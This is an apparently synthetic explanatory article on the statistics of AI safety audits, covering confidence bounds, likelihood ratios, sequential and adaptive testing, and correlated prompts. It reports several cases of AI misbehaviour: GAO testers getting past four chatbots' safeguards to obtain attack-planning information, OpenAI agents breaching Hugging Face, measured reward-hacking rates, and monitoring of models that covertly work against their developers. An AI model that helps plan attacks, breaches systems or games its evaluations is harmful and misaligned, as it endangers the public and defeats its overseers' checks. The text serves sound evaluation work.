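# What Safety Audits and Incident Reports Rule Out About AI Systems, and How to Measure It

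## Audits, evaluations, incident reports and the measures of what they rule out

Audits, evaluations and incident reports provide evidence about the safety of an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Each makes some hypotheses about the system less plausible and does not affect others. A hundred tests without a failure would be very unlikely if the system failed half the time, but almost certain if it failed once in ten thousand uses. Ruling out a hypothesis means showing that it is improbable enough to set aside, at a confidence level or probability that the auditor states. A reader therefore learns little from a report that an audit found no problem until someone works out which hypotheses have become improbable, and by how much.

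Companies and governments now rely heavily on such evidence. In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House document whose commitments include working with an independent auditor or evaluator. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the companies and the outside evaluators both consider the science far from sufficient to ensure that AI systems always behave as people intend.

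### Three sources of evidence

An evaluation tests a system by giving it a series of questions or scenarios and analysing its responses. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology, evaluated OpenAI's Astra model before its public release. OpenAI had agreed to five business days of testing, but SecureBio reported that it got four and that it had reduced the scope of its assessment. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

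An audit is an independent check of a system, or of a developer's claims about it, against criteria. The term comes from older fields. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines it as a systematic and independent process of gathering evidence and judging objectively how far the subject meets the criteria, a definition the European Union's railway agency (ERA) reproduces in its glossary entry *Audit*. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) allow the criteria to be laws, published standards or an organisation's own policies. For the most capable AI systems, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for more demanding audits in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Outsiders with deep access to non-public information would verify the developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards.

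An audit's verdict can depend on the criteria it uses. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US criminal courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found racial disparities in the tool's false positives that disadvantaged Black defendants. The developer replied that the tool was well calibrated across groups, meaning that a given score corresponded to about the same chance of reoffending in each group. Both sides used the same data, and a later check with an auditing tool confirmed both claims.

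A current example of an audit is *Artificial Intelligence*, which the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, released in November 2026. That spring, GAO investigators had covertly tested whether Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT would help someone plan an attack. Safeguards on all four systems responded with refusals, removed information and account suspensions. The investigators got past them and obtained usable information from each system in under 12 hours, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. This audit was also an evaluation, so the two categories overlap. It would still fall short of what Brundage and colleagues mean by a frontier AI audit, because GAO tested without the developers' knowledge and therefore without inside information.

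An incident report describes harm or near-harm that happened outside the evaluator's plan. *Name it to tame it*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), uses "AI incident" only for events that led to actual harm and "AI hazard" for events that could have. Its wording covers the development of a system as well as its use. In the best-known case of 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act through software tools with little supervision) breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the revelation set off a wave of similar admissions, and that California has since sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

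### Four kinds of claim

Much confusion about what evidence shows comes from treating different claims as if they needed the same support. "The system can do X" is a claim about capability. "The system tends to do X" is a claim about propensity, and "the system does X at rate p" quantifies that propensity. "The developer follows practice Y" is a claim about the company, and testing the system's answers may provide no evidence about it.

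One sound observation is enough to establish that a system has a capability. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that GAO ran four tests, one for each system. One test per system was enough to show that each could give out usable attack information, because each did so. However, the investigators assembled their plans by combining the systems' responses with outside sources and their own experience, and OpenAI asked GAO to clarify where the details had come from. It is therefore safer to conclude that the systems can supply information useful in an attack than that they can plan an attack unaided.

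No finite number of tests disproves a capability. "The system cannot do X" covers every wording of the request, every tool, every setting and every number of attempts, while any series of tests samples only a few of them. An investigator who had stopped when the safeguards first reacted might have recorded no failures for systems that later failed. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a study of tests in which people deliberately try to provoke failures, compares numerically what can be inferred from finding a harmful output and from finding none. If a test procedure wrongly reports a harmful output 1% of the time, a reproduced finding is 100 times as probable from a capable system as from an incapable one. If the output is rare even in capable systems, the absence of a finding is nearly as probable from either, however many prompts the tester has used.

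An auditor cannot strictly disprove that a system has a capability, but can show that it is improbable if a procedure that would very likely have brought it out fails to do so. Getting a system to show what it can do, or is inclined to do, is called elicitation. When elicitation is weak, failing to find a capability is poor evidence that the system lacks it.

Claims about a system's tendencies require many observations under conditions that the evaluator describes. A single lie shows that a system can lie, but it might be a rare event. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI systems, told NPR that there is now "pretty strong evidence" that current systems are not gaming their tasks to pursue some very long-term goal. To support that claim about a tendency, researchers have to examine why systems cheat as well as whether they do. Mallen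 also warned that it is very difficult to get results that are informative outside the test settings.

A claim about a rate is more exact, so it is easier to get wrong. The testing company Gray Swan measured how often models engage in reward hacking, which means exploiting gaps in a scoring system instead of doing the task. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra over 25 scenarios and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Both are harm rates in the sense that matters for ruling things out, which is the probability that one use of the system produces the harmful behaviour under stated conditions and a stated scoring rule. Kaur insists that such a rate never depends on the model alone, because a stricter judge or a more persistent attacker changes it even when the model stays the same. GAO did not claim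 a rate. According to MeriTalk, it accepted Anthropic's points that the findings held only for the moment of testing and that there were too few trials to produce statistically significant results or to rank one system against another.

Assessors can check whether a developer follows a practice by examining documents and logs, conducting interviews and using the company's own tools. Brundage and colleagues call this verification, which means confirming a specific claim, such as the amount of computing power used in training. OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with four outside assessors include this kind of work. Apollo Research is to review records of flagged behaviour and interventions, and judge whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect a model that covertly worked against its developers. A claim about a practice can also be true but worth very little. "Outside experts tested the model before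 release" is true of Astra and SecureBio, but four business days of testing are enough to make it true.

The same observation can count against a system on one claim and in its favour on another. For example, one harmful output in 520 prompts shows that the system can produce such an output. But it also favours a harm rate of 0.5% over one of 1% by a factor of almost seven, because a 1% rate would produce about five failures on average.

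### Three measures of narrowing

The most familiar measure is the upper confidence bound, the highest harm rate still compatible with the test results at a stated confidence level, usually 95%. If a system completes 300 independent tests without a failure, the bound is about 1%. To compute it, an auditor needs the number of tests, the number of failures and some assurance that the tests were sampled independently from the conditions that matter. Much of the bound's appeal is that it doesn't require a prior opinion about how safe the system is.

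Because of that omission, a 95% bound also doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the system is safe. The 95% describes the method, which over many uses will set the bound below the true rate at most one time in twenty. Suppose that of every 100 systems sent for testing, 99 have a harm rate of exactly 1% and one never fails. About five of the 99 will pass 300 tests by luck, and the harmless system will pass too. All of these systems get a bound just under 1%, which is wrong for about five in six of them because their true rate is 1%.

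A single bound also does not distinguish among the rates below it. After 300 clean tests, rates of 0.9% and 0.01% both lie under the bound, but a system with the higher rate would pass all 300 about 7% of the time, and one with the lower rate about 97%. In Gelman, Haig and colleagues (2019), *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"*, the psychologist Brian Haig objects that the standard use of one 95% interval treats all the values inside it alike, although the data have tested many of them only weakly. He prefers a series of intervals at different confidence levels, an approach he takes from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. She holds that a claim is supported only if it has passed a severe test, one that "probably would have found flaws, were they present". Her requirement is the reason to ask how likely a faulty system was to produce a given clean result.

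The likelihood ratio answers that question and sets the answer beside another. It is the probability of the result if the system is unsafe, divided by the probability of the same result if the system is safe. Below 1, the result argues for safety; above 1, against it. Multiplying the odds that the system is unsafe by the ratio gives the new odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The statistician I. J. Good called the logarithm of this ratio the weight of evidence. In base 2, the unit is the bit, and one bit doubles or halves the odds, depending on which way the evidence points. The weights of independent results can be added, which makes it easy to keep a running total.

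An auditor who wants a likelihood ratio must define "unsafe" and "safe" precisely and know how the test behaves in both cases. Kaur shows that knowing how often the test draws harm from unsafe systems is not enough. If a procedure draws harm from 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, finding no harm provides 3.17 bits of evidence for safety. If it draws harm from 90% of safe systems too, finding no harm provides no evidence either way. The ratio also leaves out the starting odds and any hypothesis the auditor did not include in the comparison. For example, a system that is safe in the test but unsafe elsewhere may fit neither definition.

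Both measures describe a result that has come in. Expected information gain, which Dennis Lindley proposed in 1956 as a measure of what an experiment provides, is for use beforehand. It rests on entropy, a measure of uncertainty that Lindley took over from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. For a yes-or-no question with probability p, entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

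The entropy of a yes-or-no question is zero when the answer is certain and reaches its maximum of 1 bit at 50%. Expected information gain is the entropy before the test minus the average entropy afterwards, with each possible result weighted by its probability. Calculating it requires a starting probability in addition to everything the likelihood ratio requires. It leaves out the stakes, so 95% certainty that a system is dangerous counts as just as informative as 95% certainty that it is safe.

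### One audit worked through

Suppose that an auditor thinks there is a 10% probability that a system has a particular fault. The audit has a hit rate of 60%, meaning that it finds the fault in 60% of the systems that have it, and a false-alarm rate of 5%, meaning that it reports the fault in 5% of the systems that are acceptable. (Both figures would have to come from trials on systems whose condition the auditor already knew.)

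A faulty system gets a clean result 40% of the time and an acceptable one 95% of the time, so a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 0.40 / 0.95, or 0.42. The starting odds of a fault are 1 to 9, or 0.111, which is a probability of 10%. Multiplying the odds by 0.42 gives 0.047, which lowers the probability to about 4.5%. An alarm has a likelihood ratio of 0.60 / 0.05, or 12, which raises the odds to 1.33 and the probability to about 57%.

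| | Before the audit | After a clean result | After an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of this result | – | 89.5% | 10.5% |
| Likelihood ratio | – | 0.42 | 12 |
| Weight of evidence | – | 1.25 bits | 3.58 bits |
| Probability of a fault | 10% | 4.5% | 57% |
| Entropy | 0.47 bits | 0.26 bits | 0.99 bits |

The alarm carries nearly three times the weight of evidence of the clean result, yet it leaves the auditor more uncertain than before. The auditor began fairly confident that the system was fine, and the alarm removed that confidence without making the auditor confident that it wasn't. Weight of evidence measures how far a result moves the odds, while entropy measures the uncertainty that remains. Averaged over both results, entropy falls from 0.47 to 0.34 bits, an expected information gain of about 0.13 bits.

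Confidence is a third way to read the same audit. A faulty system would come out clean 40% of the time, so a clean result excludes the fault at only 60% confidence. That is a weak test by Mayo's standard, and an auditor who wanted 95% confidence would need a hit rate of 95%. The 4.5% chance of a fault is low mostly because the starting probability was low. An auditor who started at 50% would still put the chance of a fault at about 30% after the same clean result.

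The measures can also rank improvements to an audit differently. In this example, removing all the false alarms would raise the expected gain to 0.23 bits, slightly more than the 0.21 bits from raising the hit rate to 80%. But a clean result would then leave a 4.3% chance of a fault, compared with 2.3% with the higher hit rate. An auditor who mainly wants to know whether there is a fault would therefore remove the false alarms, but raising the hit rate would be better if the task is to rule the fault out.

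## What a test run with no failures rules out

An auditor who has run n prompts without a failure can turn that clean result into a statement about the harm rate by asking how easily a worse system would have produced it. Call the harm rate p, and treat each prompt as an independent draw from the conditions that matter. The system then gets through one prompt safely with probability 1 − p, and through all n with probability (1 − p)^n. This probability shrinks as the harm rate rises, and the 95% upper confidence bound is the rate at which it has fallen to 5%:

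(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the zero-failure case of the Clopper-Pearson interval, which statisticians call exact because it uses the binomial distribution without approximation.

For most purposes, the bound can be approximated as 3/n. Taking natural logarithms turns the equation into n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this "rule of three" in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons who had operated on more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication. For 30 patients, the rule gives 10% and the exact formula gives 9.5%. For 300, the two differ by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. An auditor who wants 99% confidence replaces the 3 with 4.6.

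### Zero failures in 520 prompts

AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a system refuses all of them, the upper bound on its harm rate is 0.57%, or one in 174. At that rate, a product would produce about 57,000 harmful outputs in ten million uses. A system has a 59% chance of passing all 520 prompts even if it fails once in 1,000 uses, which would mean about 10,000 failures in ten million uses.

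The bound depends on how the chance of error is split and how failures are counted, and a report should state both. The figure of 0.57% puts the whole 5% chance of error on one side. A two-sided 95% interval puts only 2.5% there, which raises the upper limit to 0.71%. With one failure in 520, the one-sided bound is about 0.91%, the rate at which one failure or none would occur 5% of the time. Discarding the failed prompt, or rerunning it and recording only a pass, would wrongly lower that bound by more than a third.

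Using the bound as an estimate is also a mistake, because the system may never fail at all. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such figures compounds the pessimism beyond the original 5% level. For example, multiplying the 1% bounds of two independent safeguards gives a more pessimistic joint failure rate than a 95% bound on the product would. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* makes a similar objection to using 95% bounds in later decisions and concludes that it is "better to be candid than conservative". It recommends stating what was known before the test and carrying the whole range of uncertainty forward.

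### How far a clean result moves the odds

The bound excludes high harm rates, but an auditor may also want to know how much a clean result favours a safe system over an unsafe one. Kaur addresses this with the evidential ceiling, her term for the largest factor by which a single result can move the odds between elevated and acceptable risk on a fixed testing budget. Zero failures is the strongest possible result in favour of safety on a set of prompts, so the likelihood ratio of a clean run sets the ceiling in that direction. Rescoring or aggregating the results cannot raise it, because processing data never adds information about the system that produced it.

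If an unsafe system has harm rate p₁ and a safe one has harm rate p₀, the likelihood ratio of a clean run is

((1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀))^n

Kaur sets p₀ at half of p₁ because a 50% reduction is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. With 520 prompts and an unsafe rate of one in 1,000, the ratio is 0.77, or 0.375 bits. An auditor who began with a 50% probability that the system is unsafe would lower it to about 44%.

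Solving the same formula for n gives the number of clean trials needed for a given shift in the odds. The table shows Kaur's figures for four harm rates of the unsafe system.

| What the clean run should achieve | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds that the system is unsafe | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Give an unsafe system less than a 5% chance of passing | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
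| Cut the odds to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Each tenfold drop in the harm rate requires about ten times as many trials. Kaur uses 100,000 independent trials as an illustrative limit on what is feasible. Within that limit, a run with no failures cannot halve the odds that the system is unsafe once the unsafe rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. She doesn't claim that any particular catastrophic harm is that rare, because nobody has measured the rates well enough to say.

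These numbers depend heavily on how often the safe system is assumed to fail. If it never fails, 520 clean prompts at one in 1,000 give a ratio of 0.59 instead of 0.77, and any given shift in the odds takes about half as many trials. If it fails 90% as often as the unsafe system, the same shift takes about five times as many trials as Kaur's table lists. The ratio of 0.77 is therefore for testing whether a developer has halved the harm rate, while an auditor who wants to know whether a fault exists at all should use 0.59. Even 0.59 is weak evidence.

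A result can meet a 95% confidence standard but fall short of a likelihood-ratio standard, depending on which alternative harm rate is used for comparison. A run of 299 trials with no failures excludes a harm rate of 1% at 95% confidence. Compared with a system that never fails, the likelihood ratio for a 1% rate is 0.05, so the odds of that rate fall by a factor of 20. Compared with a system that fails 0.5% of the time, the ratio is 0.22, so the odds fall by a factor of only about 4.5.

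### When one failure outweighs a clean run

Kaur also compares a clean run with a run that contains exactly one failure. With 520 prompts and a safe system that fails half as often as the unsafe one, the two runs are equally strong evidence when the unsafe system's failure rate is about 0.13%. Below that rate, the run with one failure is stronger evidence, providing 0.96 bits at one in 10,000 compared with 0.04 for the clean run. The clean run is stronger above that rate, and at 1% it provides 3.8 bits compared with 2.8.

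The result at 1% is less surprising than it sounds because both observations are then evidence for safety. One failure in 520 prompts is fewer than a 1% harm rate would produce on average, and no failures is stronger evidence still. Kaur notes that a single failure is neutral at about 0.27% and becomes evidence against safety below that rate. A clean run is stronger evidence for safety than one failure is against it only in the narrow range between 0.13% and 0.27%. Her broader claim that a clean result can be the stronger of the two observations is less striking given that both favor safety above that range.

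Her paper is a single-author preprint, and she describes its mathematics as elementary. The basic bound goes back to a 1983 medical article by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand. A reader can check the table with a calculator, so the main uncertainties are the assumed harm rates and whether the trials are independent.

### Eight test suites

Kaur applied the formulas to eight public test suites. A suite needs 299 prompts to give a system with a 1% harm rate less than a 5% chance of passing, and seven of the eight have more than that. None has enough to do the same for a harm rate of one in 1,000. A system with that rate would pass StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts, 73% of the time. Passing all 2,100 items in the largest suite would only put an upper bound of 0.14% on a system's harm rate.

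A test suite large enough to show that a model's harm rate is below 1% can still be far too small to show that the model is safer than its predecessor. Kaur simulated comparisons between a system with a 1% harm rate and one with a 0.5% rate. The chance of detecting the difference ranged from 15% with the 250 prompts of XSTest to 59% with the 2,100 items of SafetyBench. An 80% chance would take about 3,700 prompts for each system.

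The audit assesses the size of the suites more than their quality. Kaur assumed the same harm rates for all eight, although XSTest measures how often a model refuses harmless requests and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. Neither directly measures how often a model produces harmful output. Making a suite larger also doesn't make its prompts more like real use, which she examines separately. Her practical complaint is about how developers report results. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers, she found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials.

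### Testing that a capability is absent

Most statistical tests presume that there is no effect unless the data show otherwise. That is the wrong starting point for a dangerous capability, because a small or careless test would leave the presumption of safety standing. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Bukkapatnam and Karuturi instead presume that the system succeeds at the dangerous task at least as often as a threshold the evaluator names. The evaluator rejects that presumption only if it would make the observed results improbable. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied this test to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations that reported no dangerous capability were too small for the thresholds implied by their policy claims.

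For a threshold of 1% and a 5% error rate, the evaluator needs 299 trials with no successes. A system with a true rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the threshold, would still fail this test about a quarter of the time. The evaluator can make that less likely by planning a larger test that permits one success. With 473 trials, the error rate remains 5%, and the same system passes about 92% of the time.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also use a sequential test, a method that dates from Abraham Wald's work in the 1940s. The evaluator updates a likelihood ratio after every trial and stops when the ratio reaches either of two limits fixed in advance. If the test compares a rate of 1% with one of 0.1%, each trial without a success multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by about 1.009. One success divides those odds by ten, and it takes about 254 further trials without a success to restore them. Bukkapatnam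 and Karuturi report that sequential testing needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

No sequential method can shorten a clean run below 299 trials. A system with a success rate of exactly 1% has more than a 5% chance of producing no successes in any smaller number of trials, so a rule that cleared it sooner would exceed the permitted error. Sequential methods can save trials only relative to larger fixed tests, such as those that allow for an unlucky success.

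Testing for many capabilities raises the chance of wrongly clearing at least one. If a system has 20 dangerous capabilities, each exactly at the threshold, and the evaluator tests each at a 5% error rate, that chance is 64%. The Bonferroni correction, one of two that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive for this setting, divides the permitted error by the number of capabilities. Each test then has an error rate of 0.25% and takes 597 clean trials instead of 299, so testing 20 capabilities instead of one only doubles the number of trials for each. An evaluator who claims only that all 20 are absent, and does so only if every test is clean, doesn't need the correction. If even one capability is at the threshold, its test has at most a 5% chance of being clean, so the chance that all 20 tests are clean is also at most 5%.

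### Stopping early and choosing tests along the way

Ordinary bounds assume that the auditor fixed the number of tests beforehand. An auditor who decides whether to continue after seeing the results gets extra chances to reach the desired conclusion. For the 1% threshold, no failures in 299 trials, one failure in 473 and two in 628 each meet the 5% standard if planned in advance. But if an auditor starts with 299 trials, extends the test to 473 if the system doesn't pass, and extends it again to 628 if it still doesn't, a system with a true harm rate of 1% would pass at one of the three points about 9% of the time. With unlimited extensions, an auditor can eventually get almost any result.

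Auditors also choose their next prompts based on earlier answers, which is sensible when human judgement of each answer is expensive. The tests are then not a random sample, so they cannot yield an average harm rate. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) work out what an auditor can still conclude. They define a failure mode as a group of inputs that makes up at least a stated share of all inputs and on which the system's average score is below a stated threshold. In their experiments, the minimum share was 5%.

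The method treats the audit as a series of bets. The auditor starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the system will do badly on a chosen group. If there is no failure mode, no betting strategy can be expected to increase the stake, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. This holds however the auditor chooses the groups and whenever the auditor stops. Suppose the threshold is 83% correct answers and the auditor bets that the true figure is 63%. Each wrong answer multiplies the stake by 0.37/0.17, or about 2.2, and each right answer multiplies it by 0.63/0.83, or about 0.76. Starting from 1, four wrong answers in a row take the stake past 20.

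Finding a fault can therefore be quick. In one simulation, Zhou and colleagues planted a weakness in chemistry questions, and an auditor who knew exactly where it was could expose it with 15 to 25 observations. They also audited a language-model pipeline that extracts information about patients' social circumstances from clinical notes. The pipeline agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, above the 83% threshold, but its accuracy in individual categories ranged from 58% to 100%. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories, which a check of the average would have missed.

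Passing a system takes longer. To pass it, the auditor must reject the hypothesis that their own search will find a failure mode within a budget fixed in advance. Zhou and colleagues prove that no procedure can do this meaningfully before the budget runs out, because an auditor who is still learning might find the weakness on the last attempt. Until then, a sound system's chance of passing is no higher than the permitted error rate. Even a pass at the end shows only that this search found no failure mode. It is evidence that none exists if the search strategy would eventually find any that did. In the simulations, weak strategies often passed systems that had a planted fault.

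The claim that as few as 20 observations can be enough thus applies mainly to large faults that the auditor can locate. Choosing queries well can also reduce the number needed to estimate an average difference. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) estimated the gap in a hate-speech classifier's performance between social groups to within 0.02 using 144 queries, while sampling evenly across the groups took 5,956. Neither result means that 20 or 144 clean answers could rule out a failure that occurs once in 10,000 uses.

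### When 520 prompts count as fewer

Test writers often produce many prompts from one template. If a system refuses one version it will probably refuse the others, so each additional version provides less information than a new kind of request. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

The design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. For a correlation of 0.1, Kaur calculates a design effect of 1.9 with families of 10 and 3.4 with families of 25. With families of 25, 520 prompts have an effective sample size of about 153, and the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 2% instead of 0.57%.

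She cautions that this is only a first approximation and, for a formal bound, recommends a model that represents the correlation directly. In the extreme case, where all ten prompts in a family always produce the same result, no such model is needed. The 520 prompts then amount to 52 tests, and the exact bound is 5.6%.

Failures can also cluster, for example when a long task puts a system into a state where it keeps failing. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model in which the chance of a failure depends on whether the previous test failed. With a harm rate of 1% and independent tests, the chance of 300 clean results is about 5%. If each failure has a 50% chance of being followed by another and the overall harm rate is still 1%, that chance rises to about 22%. If every test has the same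 result as the one before, the whole run provides only as much evidence as a single test.

Sampling several answers to each prompt raises the same difficulty. Kaur's example is Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2. Anthropic tested 328 prompts with five responses each, 1,640 responses in all, and reported four prompts on which the model gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. Four out of 328 gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that can produce such a response. The card doesn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so the share of harmful responses, which is closer to what users experience, can't be calculated. If all the responses had been harmless, the upper bound on that share would have been 0.18% with 1,640 independent responses, but 0.91% if the five answers to each prompt always agreed.

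The judge, whether a person or another model, also has to recognise a harmful answer. If the judge catches only 80% of harmful answers, a system with harm rate p has a recorded failure rate of 0.8p. The auditor must therefore divide the bound by 0.8, which raises it from 0.57% to 0.72%. If the judge catches only half, the bound is 1.15%. False alarms, by contrast, make it harder for any system to get a clean run.

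The effects of these weaknesses multiply. If 520 prompts come in families of 10 with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, and the judge catches 80% of harms, the prompts are roughly equivalent to 219 independent, perfectly judged tests. The bound is then about 1.4%. In ten million uses, that would allow about 137,000 harmful outputs, compared with 57,000 if all 520 tests were independent and perfectly judged.

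More testing can compensate for a judge that misses a known share of harms at random, but not for one that cannot recognise a particular harm at all. If there is a 5% chance that the judge cannot recognise the harm being tested for, an unsafe system has at least a 5% chance of a clean result however many prompts it receives, so the likelihood ratio cannot fall below 0.05.

### When a trial finds no significant difference

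Some evaluations measure what people can do with an AI system rather than what the system does alone. For these, the equivalent of a test run with no failures is finding no significant difference between people who had the system and people who didn't. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind, which randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models. Over eight weeks, the participants worked on laboratory tasks that together modelled the process of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence.

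Four of the 77 participants with AI models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group, who worked without them (6.6%). The difference was not significant, but nine successes in total are too few to rule out a large effect in either direction. The ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so access to AI might have cut the success rate by three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

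The trial was too small because the tasks proved harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. They calculated that, at the rate seen in the internet group, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. These are equivalent to an audit's hit rates. If the false-alarm rate was 5%, the lack of significance alone has a likelihood ratio of 0.64/0.95, or 0.67, for a doubling of the odds compared with no effect, and 0.28 for a tripling. It is therefore reasonable evidence against a large effect but weak evidence against a moderate one.

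Other results from the trial point towards a modest benefit. Among participants with AI models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues then combined the evidence from all the tasks in a single statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less confidence than the planned comparison, but it is hard to reconcile with a headline that AI made no difference.

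The trial makes it improbable that these models multiplied novices' success on a typical task by much more than 2.6. That conclusion applies to models available between June and August 2025, used by people with four hours of training in using them. Hong and colleagues caution against treating the result as an estimate of worst-case risk, and the models available in late 2026 are considerably more capable.

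### Extreme reliability needs prior grounds

Engineers faced the problem of very rare failures long before language models existed. Civil aircraft, for example, were required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how much failure-free testing could help show that software was this reliable.

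They considered an observer with no prior opinion about the failure rate who sees a program run for t₀ hours without failing. The probability that it will run for another t hours is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a program that has worked for 1,000 hours has an even chance of working for another 1,000. An observer would need to see a billion failure-free hours, about 114,000 years on a single machine, before a billion more had an even chance. Similarly, an auditor who considers every harm rate equally likely beforehand and sees clean results on 520 prompts should assign a probability of about 50% to the next 520 being clean, and about 0.005% to the next ten million uses being clean.

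An observer with strong prior beliefs can reach a more favourable conclusion, but most of it comes from those beliefs. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that someone who tests for 1,000 hours and wants to claim an even chance of a million hours without failure essentially has to believe the claim before testing begins. They looked for evidence that might justify such a belief. A good record with the same development method helps only a little, because after n successful projects, an observer who started with no opinion should give the next a probability of success of only (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten leave a one-in-twelve chance that the next project fails. Mathematical proofs help more, but they can contain errors, and they apply to a formal description of the program rather than to the program in actual use.

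Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, objected to readers who had drawn a fixed numerical limit for all systems from their earlier paper. The strength of the claim that testing can support depends on the system, the confidence required and the money available. Cheap computing had since made much longer test runs possible, but they argued that this moved the doubt to other questions, including whether the procedure that marks each result as right or wrong can be trusted.

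Conservative Bayesian inference partly solves this problem. A full Bayesian analysis requires a probability for every possible failure rate, which few assessors can justify. Salako and Zhao explain that the conservative version requires only the beliefs an assessor can defend, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. It then uses the set of probabilities that is least favourable to the system while still consistent with those beliefs. In the same way, the assessor can include doubts about whether the tests were independent.

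Clean tests support a much stronger prediction if the assessor already believes the system might have no relevant fault. Suppose an assessor gives this a probability of 50% and has no view about how often a faulty system would fail. After any number of clean tests, the worst-case probability that the next equally long run will also be clean is about 83%, compared with about 50% for the observer with no prior opinion. If the assessor starts at 90%, the worst case is about 97%. Salako and Muhammad (2025) derive worst-case probabilities of this kind in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*.

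The method still requires prior grounds for the starting probability of no fault, whether that is 50% or 90%. It also helps little with claims of extremely low failure rates. With a 50% prior probability of no fault, a million clean tests raise the worst-case confidence that the failure rate is at most one in a billion from 50% to only 50.02%, because a system failing slightly more often would almost certainly have passed them too. A short program that engineers have formally verified might justify a high starting probability of no fault. A high starting probability is much harder to defend for the claim that no prompt will ever make a language model, which accepts any text as input, produce a harmful answer. It is easier to defend when the claim concerns a specific capability and there are independent reasons to think the model lacks something essential to it.

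## Estimating failures too rare to appear in testing

A failure with a one-in-a-million chance per use happens about ten times a day in a product with ten million daily uses. An auditor needs about three million tests without a failure to rule out a failure rate that high at 95% confidence, by the rule of three.

Researchers have therefore looked for ways to learn more from each test than whether the model passed. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each at random according to a list of probabilities. Anyone with access to those probabilities can calculate how likely a particular harmful answer was, even when the model happened to refuse.

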